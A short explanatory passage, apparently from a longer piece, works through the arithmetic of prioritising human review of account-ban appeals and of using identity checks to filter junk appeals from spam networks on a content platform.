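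Giving priority to appeals against severe sanctions directs human review to where mistakes do the most harm. Suppose 1,000 of the original 10,000 appeals concern account bans, and 50 of those appeals are justified. If the platform sends all 1,000 to people and software triages the rest, people read 2,260 appeals instead of 1,400, and no wrongly banned user loses an appeal without human review. Appeals about single posts may have to wait longer.

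Spam networks lose accounts too, though, so much of the junk is likely to be appeals against bans. If all 90,000 junk appeals were, a platform that promised human review of every ban appeal would need people to read them all. An identity check is easier to justify for a ban than for a deleted comment, because the stakes are higher and the platform may have to confirm the owner anyway before returning an account. If the check turned away 99% of the junk, reviewers would have 900 junk appeals to read. If it also turned away 4% of the 50 wrongly banned users, two people would need another way to show that they are real, such as the account's history or confirmation from long-standing contacts.
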